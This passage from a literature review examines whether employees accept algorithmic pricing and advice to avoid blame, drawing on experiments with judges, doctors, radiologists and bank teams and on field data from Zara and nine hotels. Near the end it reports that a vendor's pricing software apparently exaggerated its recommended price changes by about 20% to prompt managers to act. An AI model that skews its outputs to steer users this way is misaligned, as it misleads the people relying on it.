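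The experiment may also understate how well real pricing software protects employees from blame. Aschauer and colleagues argue that an adviser is useful as a scapegoat only if superiors respect it, and they note that a forecasting system imposed across a company may be easy to blame even if nobody finds it socially competent. A hotel group that has bought pricing software and told its staff to use it has already vouched for it. The AI in the experiment was described in a few lines and had a visible record of bad forecasts, and nobody in the company had chosen it.

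### Handing the decision over

Other researchers have asked whether people hand a decision over to a machine entirely. This differs from leaving a recommendation unchanged, but it should appeal to anyone who wants to avoid blame.

In *The Buck Stops There*, Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014) gave 94 graduate business students a description of a software agent called TARA that would book their travel to job interviews and charge it to an account. The researchers varied how closely the university and the recruiting companies would monitor the bookings and whether students might have to explain them. Students who felt more accountable were more willing to delegate to TARA (p = 0.003). The researchers had expected these students to keep the decision for themselves, as managers tend to do when the alternative is a subordinate. They suggest that software is a convenient scapegoat, which people can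 blame "readily and without complaint".

This study is weaker evidence than Aschauer and colleagues suggest when they cite it to show that people who expect to justify a decision prefer to leave it to software. Stout and colleagues proposed the scapegoat explanation after seeing the result and had not measured whether anyone wanted to shift blame. Their analysis used how accountable each student felt, which varied for reasons other than the text the student had read. They also did not include a human travel agent for comparison. TARA's recording of every expense could also explain the result, since a record is useful to a student who expects an employer to question the bill.

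They also found that students were more willing to delegate to TARA if it had to get their approval before booking than if it acted alone. This fits poorly with the scapegoat explanation, because somebody who wanted distance from a bad booking would presumably prefer not to have approved it. Pricing staff who accept or override recommendations work under the arrangement the students preferred, with their names on the approvals.

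Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the machine?*, tested for blame avoidance in a more painful decision. They asked 288 students and young professionals in Germany to imagine running the IT side of a large company and to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. For about half the participants, the predictions would decide who was promoted, and for the rest, who lost their job. Everyone could let an algorithm make the predictions instead. If people use algorithms to escape responsibility, they should do so more often when the predictions decide dismissals than when they decide promotions.

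They did so by only 4.4 percentage points, a gap well within what chance would produce. Whether participants had first watched the algorithm make ten practice predictions mattered far more. Those who had were 15.1 points less likely to use it, even though its errors were no larger than the participants' own. Only 23% of all participants let the algorithm decide. Maasland and Weißmüller conclude that aversion to algorithms outweighs the wish to avoid blame.

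The study tests the aversion better than it tests blame, because nobody threatened to hold participants responsible for anything. The researchers assumed that participants would find dismissing people unpleasant enough to want to pass the decision on. But that unpleasantness could equally make a conscientious person unwilling to leave the decision to a machine, and the two effects would cancel out in the averages.

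A hint of this appears in the smaller groups. Among participants who trusted algorithmic forecasts more than human ones and had not seen this algorithm at work, 68.4% handed over dismissals and 48.0% handed over promotions. This gap fits the idea that people use a machine to avoid blame only when they find it credible. But Maasland and Weißmüller looked for this pattern after their main tests, in small groups, and they measured confidence after the decision, when participants may have been rationalising it.

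If the practice rounds made people less inclined to rely on a machine because they had seen its errors, experienced revenue managers should be among the least deferential users, since they see their pricing software make mistakes every week. When they accept prices they doubt, some pressure must be overcoming that reluctance, and on this evidence being able to blame the software doesn't look like a strong enough motive.

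*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment with 149 participants at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine how much real money a stranger received. The agent was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, and the researchers matched the algorithm's error rate to that of the people in the room. Each participant knew that the stranger could later raise or cut the participant's pay by up to €4.

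Participants delegated 46.1% of the time when the agent was human and 56.2% when it was an algorithm, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). They delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles, which is a good reason to delegate. The people who judged them were more lenient when the algorithm had failed, so choosing it gave some protection from blame, but delegators showed no clear sign of choosing it for that reason.

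This result can't rule out a fairly large effect. With about 75 people in each group, a difference of 10 points is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 6 points in favour of the human to about 26 in favour of the machine. Feier and colleagues chose their sample size to detect differences in punishment. Their participants also delegated only once, before learning how others would react, so they knew much less about which excuses work than a revenue manager who has explained several bad weekends to the same supervisor.

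### A number that looks objective

The studies so far treat self-protection as having someone or something to blame. An employee can also protect herself by choosing a figure that looks impartial. A manager who tells her supervisor that the price came from the system may care less about blaming the system than about showing that she had no personal stake in the price.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, provide some evidence for this. They asked 410 online workers to imagine owning a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell. Others would report it on a business loan application, where a loan officer would examine it. Each participant gave an initial estimate, received a second opinion, always 6% lower, from an estate agent or a valuation algorithm, and then gave a final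 answer.

Participants committed to a number before hearing the algorithm's, so the researchers could measure how far the advice moved them. People deciding whether to sell moved 53% of the way towards the algorithm's figure, and people reporting to a lender moved 72% of the way. Someone who began at $300,000 and heard $282,000 would therefore end at about $290,500 when deciding whether to sell and about $287,000 when reporting to a lender.

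The extra reliance under scrutiny seems to have been particular to the algorithm, since the estate agent's advice gained almost no weight. People moved 0.58 of the way towards the agent's figure when reporting to a lender, and the published averages imply about 0.57 when deciding whether to sell. If fear of overstating the value to the lender had been the only cause, the agent's advice should have gained weight too, because the advice was always lower.

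Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference, so they ran a follow-up with 101 workers, all reporting to a lender. They told half to aim for an accurate estimate and the other half to aim for an objective one. Among those aiming for accuracy, 63% chose the estate agent as their adviser, while 54% of those aiming for objectivity chose the algorithm. Overall, participants thought humans were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. Someone who shares that view and will have to defend a number might sensibly prefer the algorithm's, even if she thinks the human's would be more accurate.

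That comes close to deference despite doubt, and it is a way of avoiding blame without shifting it to someone else. The evidence is modest. The difference in choices between the two goals has a p-value of 0.07. In the main experiment, people reporting to a lender felt only slightly more pressure to justify themselves than people deciding whether to sell (3.82 against 3.44 on a seven-point scale). Participants earned a dollar for about seven minutes' work, and no loan officer read their estimates. Some may have thought harder about the task and decided that the algorithm was partly right.

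Information about the adviser's accuracy also changed whether people relied more on the human or the machine. Aghazadeh and colleagues told some groups that 90% of the adviser's past valuations had been accurate. Among people reporting to a lender, this raised the weight on the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but left the weight on the algorithm's advice at about 0.70. The researchers' explanation is that people under scrutiny take a 90% success rate as a recommendation for a human but as a reminder that a machine makes mistakes.

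This might help reconcile their findings with those of Aschauer and colleagues, whose managers could see five years of the AI's mistakes. An algorithm with no visible record can pass for objective, so following it is easier to defend than following one that has been wrong every year. This doesn't fully reconcile the findings, because the same record didn't stop managers from shifting blame to the marketing expert. Still, it suggests that pricing software would protect employees from blame most in companies where few people outside the revenue department see how often it is wrong.

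### Having to write down a reason

Requiring employees to explain every override raises c in the pricing model. Hotels that do this usually want fewer careless overrides, and forecasting research provides some support for this approach.

*Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (Goodwin, 2000) addresses the finding that people change reliable statistical forecasts for no good reason and ignore others that would make an ideal starting point. Goodwin tested three remedies in an experiment. Requiring people to record a reason for changing the forecast improved their accuracy, as did making the statistical forecast the default, so that they had to ask explicitly to change it. Asking for an adjustment instead of a new forecast helped less. A hotel uses the first two remedies if it lets staff accept a price with one click but makes them write a note to override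 it.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Against Your Better Judgment?*, recommended written justifications after surveying 149 forecasters and studying four companies in depth. Aschauer and colleagues credit this work with the finding that having to explain adjustments in writing made them both rarer and smaller. A rule that adds work to each adjustment should make adjustments rarer, but the drop in size is more surprising. If every justification takes about the same time, people should skip trivial changes first, which would raise the average size of the rest. Unless the average counts untouched forecasts as zero, people were probably also avoiding large changes that they would have found harder to defend on paper.

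Whether that is good for the company depends on how good the lost adjustments would have been. In a companion article, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average, staff adjusted 75% of the software's forecasts. Many of the changes were tiny, as if the forecasters wanted to show they were still doing their job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tended to adjust the forecasts at the top of the agenda and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. The frequent adjustments look like the opposite of deference, and they resemble the behavior of the workers in Weitzner's model who override an algorithm to avoid seeming dispensable.

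At the companies other than the retailer, adjustments reduced the average forecast error by 3.6 percentage points. Small adjustments made almost no difference, and more than a third of the upward ones went in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that if these companies had banned only upward adjustments, the error would have fallen by over 20 points. The forecasters could then not have corrected software forecasts that were too low, even with good evidence, but for them the ban would still have been worthwhile.

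When the retailer's forecasters adjusted the software's figures upward, they were often estimating how much stock the shops needed to avoid running out, which is deliberately higher than expected sales. An outsider could easily have misjudged these adjustments, because they more than doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. Scoring the forecasters on accuracy, or on agreement with the software, would have penalised them for trying to keep the shelves full. However, they still called their figures forecasts, which could have misled other managers.

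Large adjustments generally improved accuracy, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute partly to fear. They suggest that a large change takes "some nerve" because senior managers may question the forecaster if it goes badly wrong, so forecasters make one only when they have reliable information. The prospect of blame acts as a filter, as a high O does in the pricing model.

No one could tell from the companies' records how many good adjustments the same fear prevented, and the records mostly lacked reasons for the adjustments people did make. In the survey, 69% of companies said they recorded these reasons, but none of the companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

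## Experiments on whom people blame when a followed recommendation fails

An employee who accepts a price she doubts in order to avoid blame expects whoever judges the result to blame her much less if the software's price fails than if her own does. In the pricing model, she thinks A is well below O. Researchers can test this expectation by describing a failed decision to observers, varying whether the person in charge followed the software or overrode it, and asking how much blame that person deserves. The decision-makers in these studies are judges, doctors and bank staff, and the observers are nearly always strangers to them.

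### A judge, an algorithm and a fatal crash

In 2021, the legal scholar Harry Surden described the incentive judges have to follow risk scores. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high score and the defendant commits another crime, critics can point to the score, so the judge is safer adopting the recommendation. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested a very similar scenario on the American public.

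Each respondent read about a judge who puts a repeat drunk driver on probation. The driver then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. In one version, the judge decides alone. In the others, the judge receives a recommendation from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or rejects a recommendation of prison. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Before analysing the data, Ozer and colleagues registered their predictions that following the algorithm would reduce blame and rejecting it would increase blame.

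The first experiment used two samples that matched the US population, with 923 and 1,842 respondents. Respondents blamed a judge more for following or rejecting the algorithm's advice than for deciding alone, by about 9% and 6% of the scale respectively. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, and a probation officer's advice had much the same effect as the algorithm's. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the blame they placed on the judge. All these effects were small, and they didn't change whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second experiment, with 1,423 new respondents and only the algorithm as adviser, the differences were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

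The word "paradox" appears only in the article's title. It seems to refer to officials who adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions, though the algorithms don't protect them from blame when a decision goes wrong. For this audience A and O are about equal, which puts the override threshold near 0.50. A judge who cared only about public blame would have no reason to follow a recommendation she doubted.

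The second experiment also looked for an explanation of why people blamed a judge more when she agreed with the algorithm. Respondents tended to think that a judge who followed it should have relied more on her own judgement, and those who thought so blamed her more. One wrote of judges that "they hold the office". This sense that the judge had abdicated her duty accounted for about two thirds of the extra blame for agreeing. However, the extra blame was tiny, and Ozer and colleagues warn that this part of the analysis is not very robust.

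Trust in experts made more difference. Respondents with the most trust put about 33% more blame on a judge who rejected the algorithm than those with the least trust did. They put about 17% less on a judge who followed it, although this effect was not significant. Most of the sample trusted experts too little to punish the judge for disagreeing with the algorithm. A regional director who chose the pricing software and pays for it every month may be much more like the trusting minority, so the average result could be a poor guide to how a revenue manager's boss would assign blame.

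The experiment also covers only one kind of mistake, a release that ends badly, and not a needless prison sentence. The wording differed slightly between the versions with and without advice, which could matter when the effects are this small.

### Sharing a mistake with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI shares the blame for a bad team decision, as a human colleague usually does. In four studies, 1,801 people from an online panel read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loan applications, such as discriminating against some applicants or lending more than customers could repay. One member was always human, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. The story did not indicate who was at fault. Participants divided the responsibility using sliders from 0 to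 100, where a higher score put more of it on the human, or on the first human if there were two.

| Study | Participants | Whose share they judged | Share when the partner was an AI | Share when the partner was a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2, serious mistake | 602 in both versions | Another employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor mistake | | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
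| 3 | 296 | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4, as observers | 601 in both versions | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4, as team members | | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share rose by 7 to 13 points when the partner was an AI. (The paper gives one score as both 64.6 and 65.6. The higher figure would make the largest gap 14 points, but the paper's other results fit the lower one.) The increases were 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large. The minor mistake in the second study was a set of wrong file numbers that made another team work overtime. This is more like a pricing error than discrimination is, and the increase was nearly as large.

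Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. They argue that people see an AI at work as following instructions within limits set by others, and so look to the human as the one who could have questioned the result. In the second study, participants rated the human as much more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and this accounted statistically for 5.3 points of a 12.2-point effect. Neither how much of a mind they saw in the AI nor any threat to their self-worth explained the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

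These results are limited evidence about whether following the software protects a hotel manager from blame. They compare an AI with a colleague, but a manager who doesn't follow the software acts alone. Even in the scenarios where participants held the human most responsible, they gave the AI about 35 of the 100 points. The slider also forced them to take responsibility from one party to give it to the other. When Ozer's respondents rated each party separately, they blamed the algorithm without excusing the judge. A hotel's log is also less ambiguous than the bank story, because it records what the software recommended and who accepted it.

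Observers may also hold someone less responsible without punishing them less. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers who saw a person act generously on advice assigned slightly more of the responsibility to the adviser if it was human (37.5 on a 100-point scale) than if it was an AI (35.0). They held people less responsible for following human advice than AI advice, but did not punish them less. The difference in responsibility fits the behaviour of Aschauer's managers, who used a human adviser as cover but not an AI.

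People sometimes blame the AI more than its user. In one experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants rated an AI's blame for a bad outcome at 78.4 and its user's at 45.0. A fifth of their explanations mentioned the AI's autonomy. If people assign more blame to whatever seems freer to act, they should blame an AI that acts by itself more than software that waits for someone to click "accept". A hotel manager might then avoid more blame by letting the system post its prices automatically than by approving them one by one.

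### Mock juries and doctors

Jurors can make doctors pay damages for malpractice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) presented a malpractice case to US adults, 1,356 of whom passed the comprehension checks. In the case, a doctor treating ovarian cancer receives a dosage recommendation from an AI system that the hospital routinely uses. The AI recommends either the standard dose or one five times as high, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

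In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with new American and German samples. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Higher ratings mean participants judged the decision more reasonable, which implies a lower risk of liability.

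| Observers | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US public, 2023 (1,202 people) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German public, 2023 (1,358 people) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 (248 people) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

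All four groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it nearly the same. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people consider both what the AI advised and what doctors normally do. A doctor who rejects standard advice departs from both, so the low ratings for that choice reflect more than disapproval of ignoring the AI.

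The penalty has also shrunk among Americans, with the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice falling from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. The pattern held, and Tacconelli and colleagues count this as a successful replication, but a drop of more than half would matter to a doctor weighing the risk. The question's wording changed slightly between the studies, which may explain some of the drop.

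Hotels have no legal standard of care, but a supervisor can see what neighbouring hotels charged. The $230 recommendation for the conference weekend is standard in the sense that it is in line with those prices. A manager who charges $180 departs from both the software and the neighbouring hotels, and if she is wrong, she is in a similar position to the doctor who rejected standard advice. If the software had recommended $600, the medical results suggest she would risk about the same blame whether she accepted or refused it. Following the software would then protect her most when the recommended price looks ordinary, which is also the kind of price she would doubt after a private tip about a cancellation.

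Radiology allows a cleaner test because researchers can keep the radiologist's mistake the same and vary only what the AI found. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a sign of lung cancer. For the brain bleed, 56% sided against the radiologist when the story mentioned no AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it.

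The difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance. Xi and Shroff (2025) give it a p-value of 0.33 in their summary for clinicians, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. In the lung case, the figures were almost identical (63.5% without AI and 65.2% when the AI agreed). So agreeing with a mistaken AI gave radiologists no clear protection compared with working alone, while contradicting a correct one hurt them. That harm is enough to give radiologists who have an AI a reason to defer to it, because they can no longer choose to work without one.

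The incentive is modest, though. If these percentages stood in for A and O in the pricing model, the override threshold would be 73/(50 + 73), or 0.59, for the brain bleed and 0.55 for the lung case. The hotel manager who put the chance of a cancellation at 70% would still override. Blame alone would stop her only if her supervisor assigned it far more unevenly than these jurors did.

Telling jurors how often the AI errs changed their verdicts. Among jurors who read that the AI had also missed the bleed, 50% sided against the radiologist, compared with 34% of those who were also told that only 1% of the scans the AI cleared contained a bleed. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is close to perfect and sympathise more with radiologists who contradict it once they learn its error rate. That explanation makes sense for jurors who hear that half of the AI's alarms are false. Jurors told about the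 1% error rate probably decided instead that relying on the AI had been reasonable. If so, a record of good prices would better protect an employee from blame for accepting the software's next one.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports a further experiment by the same group, which suggests a way to make disagreement safer. All 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found nothing on a scan that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. A revenue manager could similarly record her own price before opening the recommendation. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, points out that it is unknown whether judging first would protect someone who agrees with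 a mistaken AI.

Jurors penalised radiologists for contradicting a correct AI, while Ozer's respondents treated a judge about the same whether or not the judge had contradicted the algorithm. One possible reason is that the bleed was already on the scan, so missing it after a warning looks careless. The judge's algorithm was making a forecast, and people may more easily forgive someone for doubting a forecast. Pricing also involves forecasting, but a supervisor who has just seen every neighbouring hotel fill up at $230 may feel that the manager should have predicted the demand.

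### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. They shut off the emergency pumps and made the accident worse. The sequence had begun with clogged filters, and managers had ignored problems with those filters for some time, but newspapers concentrated on human error. Coverage of the 2009 Air France crash that killed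 228 people similarly focused on the pilots. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft.

Operators don't always get the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to be blamed straight after a well-publicised accident, and when they could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

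A hotel manager with 1,080 prices to approve is in a comparable position. She has formal authority over every price, and her name is on all of them, but she has time to examine only a few. A compliance measure worsens this mismatch by discouraging her from changing prices for which the company holds her responsible. If her supervisor reacts as the newspapers did, accepting the software's price will not protect her from blame.

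Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also writes about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and newspapers won't report on 25 empty rooms. Experiments give the idea some support in less dramatic settings. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, found that people hold drivers responsible for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone while an AI limited them to six, four, two or one of the responses to each emergency. Those with a single option assigned no more responsibility to the AI or its developer than those who could choose freely.

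### What supervisors would do, and what employees expect

Almost none of this evidence comes from the people who decide an employee's pay. The voters and jurors judged a stranger once, after a disaster, from a page of text. The German physicians judged a member of their own profession and were more lenient overall than the public, but they had no say over anyone's career. Observers in Feier's laboratory were lenient when an algorithm had failed, which is the best sign that software can protect people from blame when money is at stake. However, the people they judged had handed over the whole decision instead of approving a recommendation. Almog's human resources specialist did affect workers' pay, but the experiment examined how the workers behaved, not how the specialist assigned blame.

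A supervisor might blame the employee more or less than these observers did. If she chose the software or told staff to trust it, blaming it would mean admitting her own mistake. If she explicitly ordered staff to follow the recommendations, she can hardly punish someone for obeying. If she pays for human review to catch errors, she could see accepting a bad price as an abdication, as some of Ozer's respondents did.

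Employees act on what they expect, however, even if they are wrong. Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI's assessment that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. Albright likewise explains bail decisions in Kentucky by judges' belief that they will be blamed less if they follow a recommendation. Ozer's results suggest the public would not blame them less, but judges who don't know this may keep deferring for the protection they think they have.

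Experience corrects only half of this belief. A manager who accepts nearly every price will eventually accept some bad ones and learn whether her supervisor blames her for them. She won't learn how the supervisor would have treated a failed override, because she never makes one. She can therefore keep an exaggerated fear of overrides for years, even if her supervisor would have forgiven a failed one.

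## Company pricing data and interviews on when staff override

Several of the companies that let researchers examine their pricing complained that staff overrode the software too often. If fear of a failed override were widespread in pricing offices, company records should show staff accepting nearly every price the software recommends, but only a few do.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied clearance prices at the Spanish fashion retailer Zara. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, studied the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of them worked. The table compares acceptance rates at the two retailers with those at the hotels Garcia and colleagues studied and with a general hotel figure from the training slides by Mohammed and Denizci Guillet.

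| Setting | What counts as following the software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zara, countries with company-owned stores | Charging exactly the recommended price that week | 61.0% |
| Zara, franchise countries | Charging exactly the recommended price that week | 46.4% |
| Nine independent hotels | Copying the recommendation exactly when changing a price | 84% |
| Zalando | Leaving the algorithm's price in place that day | About 93% |
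| Hotels in general | Not overriding the recommendation | Under 60% |

These rates are hard to compare. At the nine hotels, the software issued a new recommendation for a given room and date about every seven days, but managers changed the price only about every 35 days, or once for roughly every five recommendations. If managers copied the software in 84% of their price changes, they adopted only about 17% of all recommendations and let most of the rest lapse. The 84% also covers only cases in which the old price had matched the software's. Across all the hotels' records, the share is about 67%.

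The companies studied may not be typical. A retailer whose staff keep rejecting expensive software has a reason to invite researchers in, while one whose staff always accept its prices may think the software is a success and see no need for a study. The best-known figures showing very high acceptance are for apartment rents, and they came out through litigation.

### Clearance prices at Zara

Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season. One manager per country, helped by a small committee, decides every week which prices to cut further, and a price can't go back up during the sale. Before the software was introduced, managers worked from a weekly report showing how long the stock of each product category would last at its current rate of sale. If the stock would outlast the sale, they usually cut the price. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of their stock.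 They also liked to bring different categories down to the same price, because Zara's rules then tied those categories together and left fewer prices to set.

The old rule can reduce revenue. Suppose a shop has 100 coats and could sell 60 at €50 or 90 at €30. The lower price meets the 90% target but brings in €2,700 instead of €3,000.

Zara's software was designed to maximize revenue, even if some stock went unsold. In a 2008 trial in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. The country managers' pay rose in proportion to the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced to, but many didn't. The rates in the table come from the winter 2010 sale in 56 countries. The median recommendation that season was to leave the price unchanged, while the median manager's decision was to cut it by about 20%. Franchise managers set prices below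 the recommendation in 38.5% of cases and above it in 15.1%.

The overrides fit the old rule. For each additional week that the stock would take to sell, a manager of company-owned stores was 0.9 percentage points more likely to override, and the overrides were larger. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to status quo bias. They also think managers gave stock too much weight because it was visible, whereas revenue was a forecast on a screen.

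These managers acted on their disagreement with the software. They had no compliance measure, since Zara had deliberately left the final decision to them, and their pay depended on results. The first of the two claims about deference would predict this behavior, but Zara had no similar managers scored on following the software to compare them with.

Fear of blame could also have caused some of the overrides. Unsold clothes at the end of a sale are an obvious failure, while the revenue lost by cutting prices too early is invisible, like the $1,950 that the hotel manager saved by overriding correctly. A country manager who wanted to avoid criticism might therefore have cut prices early even while suspecting that the software was right. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca don't test this, and their records would look the same whether a manager acted from habit or from fear of leftover stock.

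The gap between the two kinds of country also has several possible explanations. Managers of company-owned stores made their decisions at headquarters in Spain and had to use the software, though they could override it. Franchisees decided on their own premises and didn't have to use it. The managers followed the software about 15 percentage points more often, and they may have done so because they felt watched. But they also gave feedback on the software's design, which could have made them trust it more.

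Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. With each additional price category to manage, managers of company-owned stores became 2.6 points more likely to override, apparently because they went back to merging prices. Franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely to override, perhaps because they left the harder problems to the software, although this result is statistically weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers who worked alongside their peers may have felt they had to prove their worth when the job got harder. Weitzner's workers similarly override an algorithm to avoid looking dispensable. If this explanation is right, being watched can encourage overrides as well as discourage them.

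Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that the records can't show whether a manager who charged the recommended price would have preferred a different one. The 61% could therefore include many cases in which managers followed a price they doubted, or none.

### Showing managers their revenue

In summer 2011, Zara then added a score for each product group to the managers' screens. The score was the revenue from the sale so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have brought in at full price. If a group began with stock worth €1 million at full price and had earned €350,000, the score was 35. This was the company's main performance indicator for clearance sales, and the software was designed to maximise it.

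The score alone did not significantly change how often franchise managers followed the software. A manager who sees a score of 35 may not know whether that is good. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own score from the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers then followed the recommendations about 9.5 points more often, relative to the change among managers of company-owned stores, and the two groups ended up following them at similar rates.

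This is the closest field evidence on how a performance figure changes the use of pricing software, and it seems to contradict the pricing model, in which an outcome measure lowers the override threshold, so staff override more of the prices they doubt. At Zara, making the outcome easier to judge led to fewer overrides. The two results are consistent if the new figure changed what managers believed. The model holds an employee's doubts fixed, but a franchise manager who could see that her early price cuts had left her behind last year's revenue had a reason to doubt the software less. Higher acceptance would then reflect growing trust. A manager who had fallen behind might also have begun copying the software to avoid blame, and the data can't distinguish this from a change of mind.

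Zara got this increase without scoring anyone on whether they followed the software, and apparently without changing anyone's pay. This suggests that some overrides happen because staff have a different goal from the one the software was designed for, and that a company can address this mismatch without measuring compliance.

The size of the effect is less certain. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so there was no randomly chosen group without it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used managers of company-owned stores for comparison, but those managers also saw the new figures and had helped design them. If the figures also affected those managers, the estimate is probably too low.

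The franchise managers who had followed the software least increased their acceptance by 15.3 points, while those who had followed it most reduced theirs by 4.7. Some of this pattern would arise simply because people with unusually low or high rates in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next. The pattern therefore doesn't show that the new figure helped most where it was most needed. However, this tendency would not explain the rise in the overall average. Even after that rise, managers followed fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

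### Copying and ignoring recommendations at nine hotels

Garcia and colleagues studied about 5.9 million daily records from nine hotels, eight of them in resorts, over roughly 14 months. The company that supplied the price recommendations provided the data. On any given day, managers changed fewer than 1% of prices if the recommendation had stayed the same since their last change, but over 11% if it had moved by more than 10%. Large moves also made them more likely to copy the recommended price exactly, which they did in 95% of the price changes that followed such a move.

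This is odd if managers treat recommendations simply as advice, because people usually become more sceptical as advice becomes more extreme. Garcia and colleagues attribute it to the effort of changing a price. A manager with little time ignores small changes in the recommendation because leaving the price alone makes little difference. A large change suggests that the current price is badly wrong, so even a busy manager reviews it. She still has little time, so she is likely to copy the recommendation, which takes one click.

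The software company would like managers to change prices sooner than they want to, because it advertises the revenue its customers gain and its algorithm can change a price effortlessly. It can encourage them by exaggerating the changes it recommends. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations overstated the warranted change by about 20%. If the algorithm's information supported raising a room from $200 to $220, it would recommend $224.

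The researchers had no access to the algorithm and inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded. When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only about 0.72% for every 1% change in the recommendation. Some of that gap arises because managers bother to type a price mainly when their own information contradicts the software. The researchers still find exaggeration after accounting for this in their model. However, managers' caution about large price changes might produce a similar gap.

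In the model, managers know that the recommendations are exaggerated and often copy them anyway. This mild deference despite doubt requires neither a boss nor a performance score. A manager who believes $220 is closer to the right price accepts $224 because working out the exact figure would take more time than the $4 is worth. The hotels were family-run, so at least some of the people setting prices may have had no supervisor to fear. The effort of working out a better price could also explain high rates of copying in larger companies, even where staff have supervisors.

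The study can't rule out fear of blame. A manager afraid of being blamed for ignoring a large, obvious warning would also copy large changes more often than small ones. Garcia and colleagues show that effort is enough to explain the records, but to establish that it was the actual reason, they would have needed to know what the managers believed or compare them with similar managers who had more time.

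Their estimates also suggest that the managers' main failing was changing prices too rarely. The managers could have learned more about the right price than the algorithm knew, but this took so much effort that they seldom did. Compared with never changing a price, the existing arrangement avoided only 1% to 3% of the losses from mispricing. Letting the algorithm set every price would have avoided 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of that gain would come from changing prices more often.

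Garcia and colleagues ask why hotels and software companies keep such an unprofitable arrangement. They suggest one likely reason: the person who makes the final decision is usually held responsible for mistakes, while the algorithm's designer largely escapes responsibility. If so, the "accept" button protects the supplier more than the manager. The human operators Elish described similarly took the blame for technology.

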